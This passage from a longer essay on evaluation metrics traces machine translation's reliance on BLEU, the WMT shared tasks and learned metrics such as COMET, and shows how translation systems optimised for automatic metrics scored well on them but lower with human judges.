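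Publishing the scores side by side lets outsiders see what a developer gave up. If the company releases B, for example, colleagues can point to the eight misquotes an hour. But the company keeps most of the power, because they can't stop the release. Users gain more power if they make the final choice themselves. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) presents a chatbot leaderboard that lets people choose which kinds of request matter to them and how much. So far the leaderboard uses only one metric, the share of comparisons that a chatbot wins.

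Limits can protect a group that would lose under a weighted score. If the company aims for the best comprehension but allows at most five misquotes an hour, it must reject B and choose A. If it instead caps the cost at $0.20 an hour, it chooses B. With both limits, only C is left. A strict limit works like a veto, and a regulator could impose one on behalf of people who have no other influence over the company.

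A limit doesn't always serve the group it appears to protect, though. Burke and colleagues describe a simulated shop that recommends its most profitable products, but only those with a predicted customer rating above some minimum. The shop set this minimum at 4.5 because that gave the highest profit, so customers benefited from the limit only as far as the shop did too. A lower minimum would have let in products that customers rejected, and a higher one would have left too few profitable products to choose from.

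Separate metrics preserve differences that a single metric would average away. In the Community Scorers, each disability organisation defined good images for itself. Separate metrics work best when people can also have separate systems or settings. Two patients can use the same model with different thresholds if one would accept two false alarms to find a cancer and the other would accept 31. But members of a community may still disagree, and a company can ignore the community's metric. Separate metrics also can't resolve a conflict over something people have to share. The deaf user and the hearing colleague may prefer different versions of the captioning app, but the version on the user's phone determines both what the user can read and how often the colleague is misquoted.

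## Does an agreed metric survive being optimised? The case of machine translation

Agreeing on a metric achieves little if the metric stops working once developers optimise for it. The community metrics in earlier sections are too new to show whether this happens, but machine translation has a record of more than twenty years. Researchers in that field shared one metric, slowly built others together, and kept asking people to judge the results.

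### How BLEU works

Researchers at IBM introduced BLEU in 2002 so that developers could test each new version of a translation system without paying people to read its output. BLEU compares the machine's translation with a reference, a translation of the same text that usually comes from a person:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of the machine's words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. Repeating a word doesn't help, because each word in the reference can be matched only once. BP is a brevity penalty, which stops a program from scoring well by translating only the easy parts. It equals 1 unless the translation is shorter than the reference, when it equals e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c that of the translation.

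Suppose the reference is "the delivery was not late". To keep the sums short, the last column uses only single words and pairs.

| Machine translation | Matching words | Matching pairs | Brevity penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the delivery was late | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| the parcel arrived on time | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 1 | 0 |

The wrong translation wins easily, because BLEU treats "not" as one missing word among five and can't recognise a paraphrase.

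With the full formula, both translations would score zero because neither shares a four-word sequence with the reference. Developers therefore usually add up the matches over a whole test set before calculating the score. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2025) point out in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* that this gives long sentences more weight. If a system matches 9 of 10 words in one sentence and 10 of 40 in another, adding up the matches gives a score of 0.38, while averaging the two sentence scores gives 0.58. In data from 2023 on three language pairs, averaging sentence scores raised BLEU's correlation with human scores from 0.43 to 0.78.

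### Why BLEU lasted

Researchers had known for years that BLEU was flawed. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared translation systems. Of these, 98.8 per cent used BLEU, and 74.3 per cent used it without any other metric or human judges. In 2019 and 2020 that share was 82.1 per cent. Meanwhile researchers had proposed at least 108 new metrics, but 89 per cent never appeared in another translation paper at the conferences surveyed.

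Researchers probably used BLEU partly to compare their results with earlier papers, as with accuracy and PSNR. Marie and colleagues also suspect that researchers felt they knew what a gain of one point meant. Reviewers could insist on BLEU too. One wrote of being "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported a rival metric without it.

The comparisons were less reliable than they looked. Nearly 40 per cent of the papers from 2019 and 2020 copied scores from earlier work, but BLEU scores depend on how researchers prepare the text, for example whether they convert capital letters to lower case. When Marie and colleagues prepared the output of one Japanese-to-English system in several common ways, its score ranged from 25.5 to 27.8. In a 2020 competition, a rival had scored 1.1 BLEU points higher than this system, less than half that range. Human judges preferred the system that came second on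 BLEU, and it also scored higher on chrF, a metric that compares sequences of characters instead of words.

Cavalin and colleagues later surveyed 345 papers from 2020 to 2023 and again found BLEU in 98.8 per cent. COMET, the most popular of the newer metrics that learn from human ratings, appeared in only 10.4 per cent. Some researchers had little choice, since these learned metrics cover roughly a hundred of the world's approximately 7,000 languages.

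Machine translation still improved greatly while BLEU was the main metric. BLEU was probably good enough to detect large improvements when systems were poor, though researchers also had yearly human evaluations to guide them.

### Building replacements together

Those evaluations take place at WMT, which began as a workshop in 2006 and is now an annual conference. The organisers publish new texts, teams submit translations, and people judge them. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the twentieth round. To reduce the chance that the texts were in the systems' training data, the organisers used news articles from February 2025, social media posts from March and April, and an amateur story that went online in April. The exception was the Japanese fiction, which dated from 1938 and 1942. For some kinds of text, the organisers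 also used a model to pick the passages that would be hardest to translate.

The way people judge translations has changed too. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, explain that from 2017 WMT's annotators gave each passage a number from 0 to 100. Two newer protocols ask them to mark errors:

- In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error and record its type and severity. A formula then turns these marks into a score.
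- In Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators mark each error as minor or major, then choose a score from 0 to 100 themselves. Having just marked the errors should make that score more reliable.

WMT also runs a contest for metrics. Researchers submit metrics that score the competing translations, and the organisers compare the metrics' scores with the human scores. The organisers repeat this meta-evaluation every year with new texts and newer systems.

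The human ratings from these contests then became training data for metrics. COMET starts with a language model already trained on text in many languages. Its developers train it to predict a human annotator's score from the original passage, a machine translation and a reference translation. Google's MetricX also learns from human ratings. Such metrics can give credit for a paraphrase. The report on the 2022 contest, which had "Stop using BLEU" in its title, found that they consistently beat BLEU.

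Learned metrics misjudge some translations because they were trained on only certain kinds. Zouhar and colleagues used COMET to score one system's translations from English into Russian, which received 0.853. When they substituted Ukrainian translations of the same texts, the score fell only to 0.797, even though the language was wrong. A file of blank lines scored 0.316, and a few of the blank lines scored higher than the real translations of the same sentences.

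COMET also learns biases from its training data. Its scores for German translations partly reflect how highly translations into German were usually rated in that data. When Zouhar and colleagues retrained it without the lowest-rated quarter of the English-to-German examples, its average score for the same German translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790.

These faults do little damage when a metric scores ordinary translations, but they can lead to extremal failure when a program searches for whatever scores highest.

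### Choosing translations by metric

One popular way to search is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. The system generates many translations of a passage, a metric scores each one using the others as references, and the system outputs the one with the highest average score. Suppose there are three candidates, and the metric gives A and B a similarity of 0.8, A and C 0.7, and B and C 0.5. The system outputs A, which has the highest average, 0.75. The idea is that a translation that resembles many others is probably right.

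Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested this with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, using 128 candidates and about 16,000 comparisons for each passage. They compared minimum Bayes risk decoding with greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most probable next piece of text at each step.

| How the system chose its output | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi-XXL | BLEU |
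|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 26.4 |
| MBR decoding with MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 18.1 |

An improvement on MetricX was expected, since MetricX had chosen the translations. Scores from the seemingly independent metrics XCOMET and CometKiwi, both relatives of COMET, also improved. But when human raters marked errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs, they found no general improvement from decoding with a single metric. In a few cases they judged the results significantly worse, although the same translations had scored significantly better on other learned metrics.

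Kovacs and colleagues call this metric bias. Tuning on one metric and testing on another doesn't avoid it if both metrics have learned similar biases, though earlier researchers had assumed it would. BLEU wasn't a reliable check either, because it fell by almost a third but the raters found no general loss of quality.

In one of their examples, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the Chinese reply means roughly "not yet, it can go out this afternoon". Greedy decoding produced a clumsy but correct translation. Decoding with MetricX produced a smoother one in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The rater gave this second translation 10 penalty points for inaccuracy, but MetricX scored it better than the correct one. Used this way, MetricX compares candidates with each other and not with the original, so a translation can score well if many candidates share its mistake.

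Earlier studies found that people did prefer translations chosen by a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that older systems wrote less fluently, so choosing the smoothest candidate improved their output more. Newer models are already fluent, so choosing by a metric now mainly picks up the metric's mistakes. If so, optimising the same kind of proxy stopped helping because the systems had changed.

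The researchers got better results by using several metrics at once. They ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. With the best-performing combination, raters found significantly fewer or less serious errors than with greedy decoding. In the shipping example, the false sentence had scored lower on both CometKiwi and COMET, so those scores could outweigh its MetricX score. The study used only one translation model and one rater per translation, so other systems may not benefit as much.

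### A winner that people ranked lower

At WMT25, 36 teams took part and the organisers added 24 other systems. This was too many for people to judge, so the organisers first ranked the systems automatically. For most languages, they averaged five metrics: MetricX, XCOMET, CometKiwi and two language models used as judges. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that some teams had optimised for these metrics and said the human results would replace the automatic ones.

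Shy-hunyuan-MT, a translation system built on Tencent's Hunyuan model, came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. Its developers had used reinforcement learning to raise its scores on a larger version of XCOMET and on GEMBA, a method of prompting a language model to grade translations. The organisers' two language-model judges also used GEMBA.

The human ranking was quite different from the automatic one. The table shows five of the language pairs in which the system came first in the automatic ranking. A range means that the annotators' scores didn't clearly separate the system from its neighbours. The human ranking also includes a human translation as a competitor.

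| English into | Human rank | Score from people (0–100) | Best score for any machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Czech | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

The Arabic result is the most extreme. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic when the task asked for the Egyptian variety, which probably explains the score of 3.2. Some metrics aren't given the name of the target language, so they can easily miss this error. Both language-model judges favoured GPT-4.1, the machine system that humans ranked highest for Arabic, but the three learned metrics favoured Shy-hunyuan-MT strongly enough to put it first overall. Averaging several metrics didn't help here because most of them shared the same weakness.

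People still placed the system level with the leaders in Italian and Korean. It has only 7 billion parameters, but it was the best or joint best in 10 language pairs among systems with open weights and at most 20 billion parameters. Training on metrics may well have improved it. Nobody compared it with a version trained without them, so we can't tell how much of its quality came from that training, or whether the training is the main reason for its lower human ranking. The organisers suggest that it may be, and they saw similar falls among other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or to choose their output.

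The organisers also used the automatic ranking to choose the 18 or so systems that people would judge in each language pair. The rest kept their automatic rank as the official result, so a good system that hadn't been tuned to the metrics could have missed human evaluation.

### The 2026 contest

The organisers changed this for the next round. WMT (2026) announced that people would judge every system, spending less effort on the weaker ones as results came in. Annotators would also rate competing translations of the same text together, a method described in *Contrastive ESA* (2026). *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) added languages such as Ladin and Northern Sámi and gave systems extra instructions to follow.

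Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) reproduces results for eight language pairs from that year's metrics contest. The passages column shows how well a metric predicts the difference in human scores between translations of the same text. The systems column shows how well it matches people's judgements of which system is better and how clear the difference is.

| Metric | Type | Passages | Systems | Average |
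|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General language model as judge | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| chrF | Matching characters | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET (2022 version) | Learned from human ratings | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| spBLEU | A version of BLEU | 0.566 | 0.885 | 0.725 |
| XCOMET-XXL | Learned from human ratings | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |

The older learned metrics had been the recommended replacements for BLEU, but a version of BLEU now did about as well as COMET and better than XCOMET. We would expect this if developers had already made the improvements these metrics could detect, but there are other possible explanations. COMET and XCOMET were trained on older, weaker translations, and they may handle longer texts and extra instructions poorly. WMT also used unusual references, built from machine translations that people had edited or a program had selected. This could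 have had different effects on metrics that count matching words and metrics that compare meanings. Whatever the cause, a developer who still relied on the winning metrics from a few years earlier would have been using poor ones.

Scores from general language models now agree best with people's, but teams can optimise for them too, as some did with GEMBA in 2025. These models may also favour their own translations. Tencent's team built a new metric, TransRubric, which averages the scores of two language models in most of its tests. One of the two, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also had the highest average score as a translator across four sets of tests, when run in a mode that reasons before answering. When an OpenAI model was the judge, DeepSeek's system came fourth, 0.6 points behind the leader. The difference could be favouritism, or the judges may apply different standards. Tencent uses TransRubric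 to guide the development of its own translation models, so the metric's agreement with people will need checking again on the models it helps to produce.

### What the checks cost, and who does the judging

Fresh texts protect against memorised answers, but Shy-hunyuan-MT still came first, because a system can learn which kinds of translation a metric scores highly and produce them for any text. Only human judges revealed the problem. The yearly test of the metrics shows developers which ones they can still use between human evaluations.

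In 2025, annotators gave about 106,000 ratings for 14 of the 16 language pairs that people judged. At the average times that Kocmi and colleagues report, that comes to roughly 2,100 hours of work for only half of the test material. No single team could repeat this for every change to its system, but a shared evaluation gives every team an occasional check on the automatic metrics it uses between evaluations.

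Human scores are also imperfect. In 2025, the correlation between annotators who rated the same passages ranged from 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic to 0.23 for Chinese and 0.17 for Maasai. A researcher who examined the Serbian results found that annotators had missed obvious mistakes and marked correct passages as wrong. When she re-rated 40 documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored higher than the human translation, but two systems near the top did noticeably worse. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that the same systems ranked differently depending on how human judgements were collected, so the final ranking depends partly on which method the organisers choose.

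The annotators were mostly professional translators, linguists and other paid bilinguals, who can compare a translation with the original. Many users can't, because they rely on translation for languages they don't read. For example, a customer who reads that an item is out of stock can't tell that the seller never said so. User ratings would therefore miss some of the worst errors.

But professionals who look for errors can miss other things that matter to readers. Literary texts received the highest scores in 2025, and Kocmi and colleagues suspect this is partly because a translation can be free of errors and still lose the author's voice. The annotators also weren't asked to test whether readers could use the translation, for example whether a patient could follow a translated leaflet.
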